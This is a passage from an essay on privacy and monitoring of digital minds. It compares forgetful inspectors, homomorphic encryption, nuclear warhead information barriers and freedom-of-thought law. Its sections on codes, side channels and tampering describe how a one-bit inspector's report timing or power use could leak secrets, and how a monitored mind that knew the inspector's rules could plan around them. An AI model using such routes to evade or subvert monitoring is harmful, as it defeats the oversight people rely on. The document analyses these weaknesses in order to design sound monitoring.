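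Shulman proposes a joint monitoring team, with members from both states, that would observe and test every citizen for violations. An open-source program would protect the monitors from tampering, and each monitor could alert the outside world independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The system would also regularly replace each monitor with a copy saved before the inspection. Each state could then let the monitors in without fearing that the other would use their findings to attack it, except to punish a violation.

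*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a similar device in an economy run by emulations, or "ems". An em can make a "spur", a copy that does a short task and then ends or retires. Police spurs could study private information and report only the violations they find. Two spurs can also enter a "safe" that lets out a single bit. Suppose one em wants another to support a plan but can't reveal the reason for it. Each sends a copy into the safe, the first copy explains everything to the second, and the second sends out "agree" or "disagree". The second em has good reason to trust this answer because it comes from its own copy. Neither the digital mind nor the public has such a reason to trust an inspector that the company built.

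Bostrom and Shulman cite both works to support their own inspector, the digital mind that discards its memories after reporting whether a crime is happening. They add that its source code could be open, so that all parties could check how it works.

### What each step protects against

Suppose the company adopts this procedure for the noon scan. Before noon, it publishes the inspector's code, and people acting for the digital mind check that the inspector looks for criminal plans and not religious beliefs. If the inspector learned from examples, the company would also have to publish the results of that training, because the checkers could tell little from the code alone about what the inspector looks for.

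At noon, the company starts a fresh copy of the inspector from a saved state. This copy has never scanned anyone, so it can't combine what it sees with what another copy learned yesterday from the friend in the quarrel. It has access to all of the mind's processing, which protects the public because the mind can't hide a plan in a part the inspector doesn't examine.

At one o'clock, the inspector sends its verdict through a channel that carries only one word, so the song can't leave the machine. Shulman's monitors would send their messages publicly, so that no party could receive a private report. Public messages suit treaties better than minds, because a public "yes" could make an innocent mind look like a criminal. The company could instead send the same verdict to the mind's representatives. The company then erases the copy, so that nobody can question it later or steal its memories.

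Erasing the whole copy is safer than asking the inspector to remove its own memories of the hour. To remove those memories, the inspector would have to find every trace of them itself, including any dislike it had formed of the mind. Going back to the saved state removes all the traces, including any that no one could have found.

Erasing the inspector's memory also removes whatever it learned about its job. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that relying on brief copies of a single emulation could greatly reduce innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what the copies learn into one mind. An inspector that starts afresh every hour may mistake thoughts about the same crime novel for a real plan every time. The company could train a better version on these mistakes, but it would then have to keep the thoughts that caused them.

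### The forgotten diary

Suppose a woman reads her brother's diary from beginning to end and writes on a slip of paper that it mentions no crime. That night she hits her head and loses all memory of the day. If her brother then finds out, he would be right to say that she had read his diary, because her injury didn't change what she had done.

The argument that nobody read the mind fails here for the same reason. Its first premise is that to read a mind, someone must *come to know* its thoughts. The sister came to know what was in the diary, even though she no longer knows it. If the inspector is a mind that understood the song, it has read the song, and the erasure at one o'clock doesn't change that.

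Forgetting sooner would not help the company much either. If the sister had forgotten each word before she reached the next, she would not have understood a single sentence, and it would be fair to say that she hadn't read the diary. But she also couldn't have written the slip of paper. An inspector that works by understanding has to remember enough of the story at once to see that the robbery is fictional.

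Her brother may still be relieved that she has forgotten, because nobody will tease him about what he wrote. On the access account, he lost some privacy while she knew his secrets and arguably regained it when she forgot them. Her forgetting matters a great deal to him, but it doesn't change whether she read the diary.

Bostrom and Shulman claim only that inspectors could work without "legitimately private information leaking to the outside world". That can be true of an inspector that has read everything, so a company that proves nothing leaked has not proved that nothing was read. The leakage formula gives the same result for a forgetful reader and a simple probe if the two would reach the same verdict on any given set of thoughts. Information can also leak without being read. If a faulty program posted the recording of the noon hour on a public website, the song would have leaked before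 anybody opened the file.

The word "legitimately" also requires somebody to decide which thoughts deserve protection. A plan for murder presumably doesn't, but a government might say the same about a plan for an illegal demonstration.

Forgetting can also hurt the mind being scanned. An inspector that disliked what it saw of the quarrel might be readier to answer "yes", and erasing the inspector destroys the best evidence of why it gave that answer. The EU's Court of Justice worried about similar opacity when it ruled out self-learning systems for screening air passengers. The company could have a fresh copy of the inspector repeat the scan, but only if it had kept the recording. A mind that wants to appeal against a verdict may therefore have to let the company store its thoughts for longer.

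### What the inspector is owed

If the inspector is a mind, the procedure protects one mind's privacy by creating a second mind and erasing it an hour later. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember", rather than death. Shulman writes that deleting an emulation and replacing it with last night's copy might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out, on views that emphasise psychological similarity.

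Philosophers disagree about much milder cases. Shulman cites a survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer towards death. That copy keeps every memory, whereas the inspector's replacement has no memory of the last hour. Someone could therefore think that the person survives the copying and still object to erasing the inspector.

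The inspector might also suffer during the scan. If it was looking for the abuse of conscious beings inside a digital mind, it could spend its hour watching torture. Erasing its distress afterward would not prevent that distress, just as the sister's injury did not prevent her from reading the diary. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, the distress adds up over many scans, even though each copy believes it is doing its first.

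Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without it. They add that consent is not reliably sufficient, particularly if it was engineered or if one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an exploited underclass. Both problems could easily arise with an inspector, because the company would want the most loyal emulation it could find and would copy it for every scan. Shulman would select trustworthy emulations through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. To select an inspector this way, the company would have to search its mind far more thoroughly than the inspector searches anyone else's.

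A copy can't warn the next one that the work is worse than it agreed to, and it can't complain because it can send only one of two one-word messages. The company could allow a third message, "I want to stop". This would raise the most that a report could reveal on average from one bit to about 1.6 bits. That seems a small loss of privacy for giving the inspector a way to stop, though some copies would probably stop because of what they had seen, and their message would then reveal something about the mind.

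Compensation is harder to arrange. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AIs so that they can receive benefits once it is safe to give them. But the inspector that did the scan remembers the song, so preserving its state would defeat the purpose of erasing it. The company could instead compensate the version saved before the scan, but that version hasn't done the work. Whether this compensates the right individual depends on which side is right in the same disagreement about survival.

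### Scanning encrypted thoughts

Computers can analyse some data without anyone collecting it in readable form. In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel gave the example of police looking for someone who has robbed three banks. The police could collect the records of every phone near each bank and look for one that appears in all three sets, but this would expose tens of thousands of people. Cryptographers have shown how to find the names common to all three sets without revealing any of the others. Garfinkel believed that the Estonian government had used a related method to find tax fraud in companies' private records.

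Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. Suppose, as a toy example, that the numbers 4 and 7 represent a moment of the mind's thought, and a simple probe weights them by 3 and 2. The score is 3 × 4 + 2 × 7 = 26. The probe returns "yes" for any score above 20.

The mind's own software hides the two numbers by adding a random secret to each and keeping only the last two digits of the sum. If the secrets are 61 and 88, 4 becomes 65 and 7 becomes 95. The software sends 65 and 95 to the inspector and the secrets to a court.

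| Who calculates | Numbers received | Calculation | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 65 and 95 | 3 × 65 + 2 × 95 = 385 | 85 |
| Court | 61 and 88 | 3 × 61 + 2 × 88 = 359 | 59 |

The inspector sends 85 to the court, which subtracts 59 and gets 26, so the verdict is "yes". The inspector never saw the 4 or the 7, and its 65 could have stood for any number from 0 to 99. The court saw only random secrets and the final score. But if the two pooled their numbers, they could recover the thought. And if the mind reused its secrets, the inspector could see how the mind's thoughts had changed.

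In practical schemes, the key holder doesn't have to repeat the calculation and can use the same key many times. *Fully* homomorphic schemes can both add and multiply encrypted numbers, which is enough to build up or closely approximate other calculations. They can also compare the score with the threshold while the score is still encrypted, so that decryption reveals only the "yes".

Trask (2017), in *Safe crime detection*, proposed combining homomorphic encryption with neural networks to detect criminals and terrorists without surveilling innocent people. His prototype detected spam. *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 2)* (2017), a worked example inspired by Trask, shows one way to divide the work. Alice trains a spam classifier, encrypts it and sends it to Bob, who runs it on his emails. Bob returns encrypted scores that only Alice can decrypt. She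 never receives his emails, and he learns neither how her classifier works nor which emails it labels as spam.

In this arrangement, Bob's emails stay private because they never leave his computer. The encryption hides the classifier from him, so he can't tell whether Alice is really looking for spam. A government in her position could send him a classifier for political opinions instead. Garfinkel describes work by Joshua Kroll that might help, in which an authority uses a cryptographic proof to show that it is following an approved procedure without publishing the details.

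The digital mind is worse off than Bob, because it doesn't own the computer it runs on. An encrypted classifier does little to protect it if the company can copy its thoughts directly from the servers. Encrypting the thoughts just before the scan would be too late, because the company would already have had them in readable form. The mind would need to do all its thinking under encryption, with a key that the company didn't hold.

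### What encryption costs

A probe's weighted sum is one of the easier calculations to run under encryption, as the 2017 spam classifier suggests, but a language model is much harder. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) explains that programmers have to express the whole model as additions, multiplications and rotations, which shift the encrypted numbers within a block. Other methods split the data among several computers, as the toy example did. They can support relatively large models, but they generally need many rounds of communication and send large volumes of data.

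Llama 3 8B is the largest model in the tests that *Cachemir* (2026) reports. It has eight billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, which makes it a small language model by current standards. The tests ran on a server with a 192-thread processor and a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the settings used, one encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers and can take up to 29 megabytes, about 440 times the space those numbers would need unencrypted at 16 bits each. Encrypted models also rely on approximations, whose errors could change a verdict in a close case.

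Adding hardware doesn't always make the calculation faster. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that programs planned by another system, Cerium, ran more slowly on eight graphics processors than on four, because the processors could exchange only 63 gigabytes per second. A company that wanted a reliable inspector might therefore find a simple probe affordable and a language model very expensive. Encrypting the mind itself would cost even more, because the company would have to pay for as long as the mind ran, not just during scans.

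Encryption doesn't guarantee that the inspector reads nothing, either. If a digital mind can compose a song while running encrypted, an inspector that understands songs can presumably understand that one while running encrypted too. Nobody outside the calculation sees the thoughts, but the inspector may still have read them. The company has a much better claim that nobody has read anything if the inspector is an encrypted probe.

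### Red lights and green lights

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. They need to know that an object is a real warhead, but its owner can't let them learn how to build one. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead, analyses the data and shows only a green or red light. Like the noon scan, it examines everything but reports only one of two answers.

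Britain and Norway built such a device while working together on ways to verify that a warhead had been dismantled, the first collaboration of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without them. According to Høibråten (2011), in *NWS and NNWS*, each country built a prototype from a design they had agreed on, using simple, commercially available parts. A detector measured gamma rays, and a control unit showed green if the object contained material for a bomb. In an exercise, Norway played the nuclear state "Torland" and Britain played the inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". Cobalt-60 stood in for the plutonium in a mock bomb.

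Høibråten writes that an information barrier is only as good as the trust that the parties place in it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, divide that trust into two requirements. The owner has to be sure that the device gives away no secrets (certification), and the inspectors have to be sure that its light shows a genuine result (authentication). The owner will probably keep the device before the inspection and could tamper with it. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that a dishonest inspector could siphon off data, and a dishonest owner could make a harmless object look like a warhead.

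Glaser and his co-authors therefore proposed an inspection that never records the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, he can be confident that the bags did too, but he can't work out how many marbles came from either bag.

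For warheads, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The owner loads two arrays of detectors with the same random numbers, one from 0 to 7 at each point. One array then measures a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine, and the other measures the object they want to check. If a point starts at 5 and the measurement adds 4, it shows 1, because the count returns to 0 after 7. The inspectors can look at every number, since each is as uninformative as the 65 in the toy example. When they subtract one array from the other, the random numbers cancel out, leaving only the differences between the two objects. In computer simulations, the comparison detected an object from which someone had removed 800 grams of plutonium.

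The owner might try to pass off a fake by loading the arrays with different numbers that hide the discrepancy. In a later version, the inspector guards against this by choosing at random which array measures which object. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A cheat has an even chance of passing each round and a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five.

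*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the fuller version in *Nature*, suggests that the technique could also allow comparisons of personal data "without measuring the data in the first place". This is a much stronger protection than forgetting, because the warhead inspectors never learn the design, while the sister in the diary case knew everything for an afternoon.

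But the method compares an object with a known example, and the company has no example of the plan it is looking for. It could perhaps use the method to show that a mind is an exact copy of an approved one, but the two would differ as soon as they had different thoughts. To look for a new plan, the company needs something closer to the older information barriers, which can test for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser and colleagues warn that this makes cheating easier, because an owner who knows the thresholds knows exactly what will escape detection. A mind that knew the inspector's rules could likewise plan around them.

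The British and Norwegian teams also left open what Høibråten calls the "initialisation problem", which is how to confirm that the object first presented is the declared weapon. The problem could be worse for digital minds because they are so easy to copy. An owner could present an innocent copy for inspection while the one with the criminal plan ran on another server.

### Codes, side channels and tampering

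Even a one-word report can carry a hidden message. A corrupt inspector could use "yes" and "no" to report whether the mind believes in God. If it could also choose which second within an hour to report, the timing alone could pick out one name from a list of 3,600. Shulman's short public messages reduce this danger but don't remove it. The company would also have to fix the time of the report, for example by releasing every verdict at exactly one o'clock.

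Side channels are physical traces that unintentionally reveal information. An inspector might take longer or use more electricity when it examines a crime novel, and anyone who measured this could guess what the mind was writing. Homomorphic encryption generally helps with timing, because the computer can't decrypt the thoughts, so its steps can't depend on them. It is much harder to keep time and electricity use constant for an inspector that thinks freely about what it finds.

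Publishing the inspector's code doesn't show that the company ran that code at noon, and the code might contain a hidden flaw. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this danger in AI systems that enforce treaties, where a side with less expertise might miss a "Trojan horse" planted by the other. They suggest that the less expert side could design the system and the more expert side could check it. For the noon scan, people acting for the mind would design the inspector, if they could build a good enough one, and the company would approve it.

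The hardware can also mislead people. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out that nobody can currently fully inspect the tiny circuits of a modern digital chip. The researchers instead demonstrated an analogue information barrier that could tell highly enriched uranium from a hoax made of depleted uranium. Warhead inspectors may therefore be able to avoid digital chips, but an inspector of digital minds can't, because the mind's thoughts are on those chips.

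### Proving that something is gone

The forgetful inspector also depends on a deletion that outsiders can't see. Ideally, according to *Proving Erasure* (2019), the server would give them a token certifying that the data no longer exist. Such proof is impossible in general for ordinary digital data, according to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022), because a server could always have kept another copy.

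If everyone knows how much memory a machine has, it can give a limited proof that it has erased what it examined. The checker sends it enough random data to fill the memory, then asks for the data back. If the machine returns the data correctly, it had no room left for anything else. But this works only if the machine has no access to other storage, and a company that hosts digital minds will have plenty.

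Quantum physics offers a stronger guarantee, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Cryptographers have designed ways to encode data in such states so that a server can prove it has deleted the data. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* combines this kind of proof with homomorphic encryption, so that a quantum server could compute on encrypted data and then prove it had deleted the data. This would not help a mind whose thoughts had already passed through an ordinary computer in readable form.

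The company could also save a copy of the inspector at one minute to one, then let the original report "no" and be erased in front of witnesses. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so this need not be expensive. The saved copy would remember the song and the quarrel, and could explain them to anyone who asked. A saved copy of an encrypted scan, by contrast, would be unreadable without the key.

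## Freedom of thought: what a scan can do to a mind nobody has read

Suppose the company does everything it can to keep anyone from reading the digital mind. Its inspector is a simple probe that understands nothing, the verdict at one o'clock is "no", and no recording survives. The argument that nobody has read the mind then succeeds, but the mind may still have good reasons to object to the scan.

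### Lessig's worm

In *Code v2*, the law professor Lessig (2006) imagines that the FBI is looking for a missing classified document that is illegal to possess. The FBI releases a worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers. The worm scans all of every hard disk it reaches. If it finds the document, it alerts the FBI. If not, it erases itself without the computer's owner ever knowing it was there. Adler, in *Cyberspace, general searches, and digital contraband*, considers a similar automated search of the whole internet.

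The Fourth Amendment was a response to general warrants, which let the king's officers search people's homes without suspecting them of anything. The worm also searches without suspicion, but it doesn't break down doors and can't read anyone's letters. In 1791 nobody could search every house without disturbing the people inside, so the drafters never had to decide whether the problem was the lack of suspicion or the disturbance. Lessig calls this unsettled question a "latent ambiguity" and describes three purposes that a ban on general searches might serve.

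If the purpose is to spare innocent people the burden of a search, the worm is consistent with it. The noon scan is too, as long as it doesn't slow the mind down and the inspector makes no mistakes.

If the purpose is to protect people's dignity, the worm defeats it, because on this view the state needs a good reason to search anyone, even someone who will never notice. Lessig illustrates this with a night he spent riding with the Washington police. Officers were holding three youths against a wall because they had been near a car when its alarm went off. One shouted that he had never done anything illegal and that this happened to him constantly. His friend told him to calm down because it would be over in a minute, but he was objecting to being treated as a criminal, however briefly. The German judges similarly called being checked a burden in itself.

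Lessig finds the indignity harder to identify when a computer does the checking and nothing happens to the people it clears. The youth at the wall was insulted partly because he could see what the police thought of him, and a mind scanned in secret sees no such judgment. But people can be wronged by things they never find out about, such as malicious gossip, so the mind may still have a complaint.

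The remaining purpose is to limit what the state can punish. Lessig takes this idea from William Stuntz, who argued that the Fourth and Fifth Amendments made some laws nearly impossible to enforce. In the eighteenth century, the only good evidence of sedition was probably the suspect's own papers or testimony. If prosecutors could get neither, a law against sedition was of little use.

Lessig thinks automated searches could respect this purpose if the authorities left such crimes off the list of things to look for. That is weaker protection than Stuntz described, because whoever writes the list can change it. Governments have always struggled to punish unspoken beliefs because they couldn't tell who held them. A good enough inspector would remove that obstacle, and a government could then enforce a ban on a belief as easily as a ban on planning a robbery, without anyone reading a thought.

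### Domination

The company has power over the mind even if it never asks the inspector an improper question. Some political philosophers call this kind of power domination. Sorell, in *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination*, uses Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere, with impunity, in some of the other's choices. A slave whose owner is kind, or too busy to give orders, may do as he likes all day, but he still isn't free, because the owner could stop him at any moment.

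Sorell uses the idea to explain what is wrong with bulk collection, which he doesn't consider very intrusive. A hidden bug in a bedroom exposes people at their most private. The NSA's telephone programme mainly recorded which numbers had called which, and the records were searched by software rather than by a curious person. Sorell compares most of the stored data to letters buried in earthquake rubble, which somebody could dig up and read but almost certainly won't.

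He also rejects comparisons with the Stasi, the East German secret police. From 1960 to 1989, East Germany enlisted 250,000 to 500,000 informants, who reported on their colleagues, friends and relatives to enforce a political orthodoxy. He concludes that the American system dominates at most a tiny fraction of the population, the people whom the data might link to a terrorist, whereas the East German state dominated everyone. He thinks the main problem with bulk collection is that too much of it is secret for elected legislators to oversee it properly.

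That fraction seems too small on Pettit's definition. An owner dominates the slaves he ignores as well as those he orders about. If an agency can change its search terms without an effective check, the people it ignores today are in the same position. Sorell's estimate is right only if the law actually stops the agency from turning its attention to them.

Sorell's reasons for considering bulk collection mild also don't apply to the noon scan, except for his point about curiosity. He identifies three especially private zones, the body, the home and the mind, and considers the mind the most important because people use it to decide who may enter the other two. The inspector works inside that zone and examines the thoughts themselves rather than a list of calls.

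A company that can pause, alter or delete a mind whenever it likes already dominates it, but a scan extends the company's power to what the mind thinks in private. A slave owner who can't tell what a slave is thinking can punish only what the slave says and does, so thought is the one part of life the slave can keep from him.

Domination depends on unchecked power, so checks can reduce it. Lessig would permit automated searches without suspicion if the authorities described the purpose of the search and someone reviewed the algorithm to certify that it matched that purpose. A court would have to approve any action against an individual, including a further search. With very limited exceptions, the authorities could not use what they found to pursue anything else. Under such rules, the company would need a judge's permission to shut the mind down after a "yes", and it couldn't change the scan's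 target from robbery to religion.

Before automation, a shortage of human watchers was a practical limit on surveillance. Richards points out in *Secret Government Searches and Digital Civil Liberties* that communities could also object when they noticed the watching. Secret digital searches largely remove both limits, which is a reason to put checks into law. A digital mind has even less protection of this kind, since it may have no community to object on its behalf.

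### Chilling effects

People who know they are being watched may restrict themselves, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Snowden's leaks in June 2013 gave researchers a chance to measure this. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which he selected using the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism keywords. The data included 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014.

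Penney also had 415 internet users rate the topics. They rated how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.62. Penney considers this noteworthy because it was higher than their other ratings, but it is still below the midpoint of 3.

Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the leaks than before. Views might have been falling anyway, so Penney fitted a model that allows for a sudden jump and a change of trend:

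views = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (months since the start) + *b*₂ × (0 before the leaks, 1 after) + *b*₃ × (months since the leaks)

Here *b*₀ is the starting level, *b*₁ is the trend before the leaks, *b*₂ is the sudden change and *b*₃ is the change in the trend. The sudden change was a loss of 995,085 views, over 30% of the total for May 2013. Conflicts in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas in two of the months, so Penney repeated the analysis without that article. The drop was then just under 25%, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month before the leaks became a fall of about 26,000 a month afterwards. This lasting decline appears only when the Hamas article is excluded. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by 15% at the same time, which leaves roughly ten percentage points that a chilling effect might explain.

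The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's care but points out that he counted only desktop views of the 48 articles, at a time when readers were moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so this shift could have made the articles seem to lose readers by comparison. It would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden drop.

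A more damaging criticism came from the statistician Alan Salzberg, whom the Justice Department asked to respond to Penney's evidence in the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit against the NSA. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objects that views peaked in April 2013, possibly because of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the leaks. He also found that views in later years, up to 2018, were about the same as in 2012 to 2014, even after he corrected for phones. Salzberg was working for the defendants, and Penney defended his method in a reply. But the leaks can't explain a fall that began before them, and a model that allows for only one change, in June, would tend to attribute the whole fall to them.

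Other studies give mixed results. Marthews and Tucker compared Google searches before and after the leaks and, according to Penney, found a 5% fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms. *The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) cites the 2017 version of their study for a 10% fall in searches for terms that might get the searcher into trouble with the government. Penney also describes a study by Sören Preibusch, who used data on Bing searches and the anonymous browser Tor and found that people's behaviour changed after the leaks but the change "faded quickly". An experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online chilled behaviour. Overall, the evidence suggests that surveillance deters some people from looking some things up, perhaps only for a while.

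These studies measured what people did, not what they thought. McCarthy-Jones describes a 1956 experiment that came closer to measuring thought. Eriksen and Kuethe gave people 15 words, asked what other words came to mind, and gave them an electric shock for five of the answers. When the participants went through the list again without shocks, they gave the punished answers less often, and some didn't realise that the shocks were the reason. A digital mind that suffered for every "yes" might likewise stop having certain thoughts without deciding to. This is speculation, because all the evidence is about humans, and suppressing a single word is much simpler than abandoning a line of thought.

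A scan can't discourage people from thinking freely if they don't know about it. A company could avoid this chilling effect by scanning in secret, but its power would then be harder for anyone to check. The objection from domination therefore applies to secret scans even though the evidence on chilling doesn't.

### Thoughts that nobody sends

When Ana emails her brother, she gives the message to a company and expects somebody to read it, but she doesn't send her thoughts to anyone. *Mental Privacy* (Wallace-Wolf 2020) argues that people need to think by themselves before they are ready to think with others. Someone who finds out what they think too soon has joined their thinking uninvited, like a guest who arrives while the host is still preparing the party. This explains why reading someone's diary is wrong even if it records only what they had for lunch.

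The explanation helps the company, however. Wallace-Wolf holds that thinking with someone partly consists in being aware of what they think. A probe isn't aware of anything, so it can't think with the mind it scans. If nobody has read the mind, the noon scan hasn't interrupted its solitary thinking in this way. But Wallace-Wolf also objects to burdening thought with punishment or other consequences that distort or stop it, and a company can impose those on the basis of a verdict alone.

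A digital mind may also have nowhere else to think. People who distrust email can meet in a park, or keep their opinions to themselves. Lessig points out that even Winston in Orwell's *1984* knows what the telescreen can see and where to hide from it. The digital mind can't hide by staying silent, because the inspector examines its silent thoughts too. Lessig tolerated automated searches, but he also supported a legal right to communicate anonymously, or at least under a pseudonym that only a court could uncover. An equivalent for digital minds might be some hours, or some part of their processing, that no inspector may examine. The drawback is that a mind with a criminal plan would work on it during those hours or in that part.

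Human rights law protects thoughts more strongly than messages. A state can justify interfering with the right to private life, as the British government tried to do for its bulk interception of messages. McCarthy-Jones explains that freedom of thought, which Article 9 of the European Convention and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect, is absolute. No state may interfere with it, even in a public emergency. He divides it into rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to have them manipulated and not to be penalised for them.

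It is unclear whether keeping one's thoughts private falls under freedom of thought or the right to privacy. If it falls under privacy, a court order based on strong evidence could justify searching a person's mind, whereas nothing could justify the search if it falls under freedom of thought. The treaties that set out these rights protect human beings, so applying either right to a digital mind would take a further step.

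The absolute protection of thought dates from a time when hardly anyone thought a state could violate it. A 1942 US Supreme Court opinion stated that "the most tyrannical government is powerless to control the inward workings of the mind". Delegates who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights remarked that the inner sphere would hardly need protecting if people never expressed it. This looks like another of Lessig's latent ambiguities, because nobody had to decide whether the right should remain absolute once searching a mind became possible and might prevent a murder.

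McCarthy-Jones wants to extend absolute protection to diaries and internet searches, which he regards as forms of thinking. Yet he concedes that society might want to let judges issue warrants to search a mind, as they do for a home. He adds that most such searches would make sense only if it could be right to punish people for the thoughts found.

### Punishing thoughts

Wallace-Wolf defends the traditional rule that the law may punish someone for taking the first step towards carrying out a crime, but not for believing that the crime should be committed or intending to commit it. He argues that people need the opportunity to think about what to do. A woman who seriously considers killing her husband may think it through and decide against it, and a law that punished her for considering it would punish the thinking that stopped her. Wallace-Wolf admits that the rule has a serious drawback,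 because the police must leave alone someone who is determined to commit a crime but has not yet begun.

American judges have disagreed about where thought ends and action begins. The plaintiff in *Doe v. City of Lafayette*, a convicted sex offender, had driven to a park, watched children there, had sexual thoughts about them and left. An anonymous informant told the authorities, and the city banned him from all its parks, although he was no longer serving a sentence or on probation. McCarthy-Jones recounts that a three-judge appeal panel overturned the ban in 2003 because it punished "pure thought". The full court restored it in 2004, reasoning that the city had acted because of what Doe did rather than what he thought.

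The noon inspector looks for plans, so a "yes" may mean only that the mind intends to do something. If the company then deletes the mind, it imposes the most severe penalty available before the mind has acted, and possibly minutes before it would have dropped the plan. A mind that expects deletion has the same reason to be afraid of thinking whether the company means to punish a thought or prevent a crime, although the distinction matters legally. The company could more easily defend a milder response, such as checking the mind's outgoing messages for a while, because the mind would still be free to drop the plan.

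It may also be hard to recognise when a digital mind has gone beyond thinking about a crime and taken a first step towards it. A burglar who buys a crowbar has visibly taken that step. A digital mind might write a program for breaking into a bank's computers entirely within its own processing, yet the finished program is as much a tool as the crowbar.

### Mind crime

The rule against punishing thoughts is easiest to defend if a thought can't hurt anyone until the thinker acts on it. That may not be true of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could abuse conscious beings inside its own mind, which they call mind crime. They also hold that what a being is made of and how it came to exist shouldn't reduce its moral status. An AI that tortured a person it had imagined in enough detail might therefore have a real victim, even though it had only been thinking.

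Their discussion of acting shows how easily it might happen. They think a contented digital actor may play a character in pain, as human actors do. But a digital "method actor" might model the character so completely that the model suffered while the actor felt fine, and they would not permit that. The mind that plotted a crime novel could likewise make the victim of its fictional robbery suffer. It would then have hurt someone, which a mind still planning a real robbery would not have done.

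The case for monitoring is that without it, nobody could discover the abuse. Neighbours may hear a child crying, and a teacher may notice bruises, but a being inside another mind has no neighbours or teachers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that digital minds could be created, imprisoned, mistreated and murdered without anything leaving the computer. They suggest that society may need some counterpart to child protection services and will have to be able to monitor privately owned computers. A fast mind could also harm many more victims than a human abuser.

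They therefore think freedom of thought has to be adapted for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires. They would combine the monitoring with an inspector that forgets what it saw. They propose all this "very tentatively", but anyone who accepts that a digital mind can suffer will find it hard to dismiss the possibility of one suffering inside another.

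Bostrom and Shulman's other reason for close surveillance, that criminally inclined AIs might be highly dangerous, also challenges the rule against punishing intentions. That rule relies on the police having time to act between the first step toward a crime and the crime itself. A digital mind might finish a cyberattack within a second of starting it, so police who waited for a first step might be too late. Bostrom and Shulman expect this danger in "some phases" of the transition to machine intelligence, which doesn't support permanent surveillance. They also say that misaligned AIs may be owed compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety.

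Mind crime is a strong reason to limit the privacy of thought. Parents can't use the privacy of the home to hide their abuse of a child, and a mind has no better claim to hide its abuse of a conscious being it created. But this justifies looking only for victims, and the noon inspector looks for plans. A company that wanted to scan for planned robberies would still have to rely on the argument from danger.

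Looking for victims would be difficult too. The inspector would have to determine whether a character is suffering or merely described as suffering, when it is hard enough to tell whether a whole AI system is conscious. An overcautious inspector might flag many of the novelists it scanned. It could intrude less by first measuring how much computation a mind devotes to each character, then ignoring those that are probably too simple to suffer.

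Writers on AI welfare, the study of what people may owe AI systems for the systems' own sake, usually discuss surveillance as a possible harm to the system being watched. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) include it among the safety measures that would raise ethical questions if used on humans. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between making AI safe for people and treating AI systems well. Bradley and Saad's story of the emulation Emma suggests a similar tension. But monitoring that intrudes on one digital mind may be the only way to protect another from mind crime.
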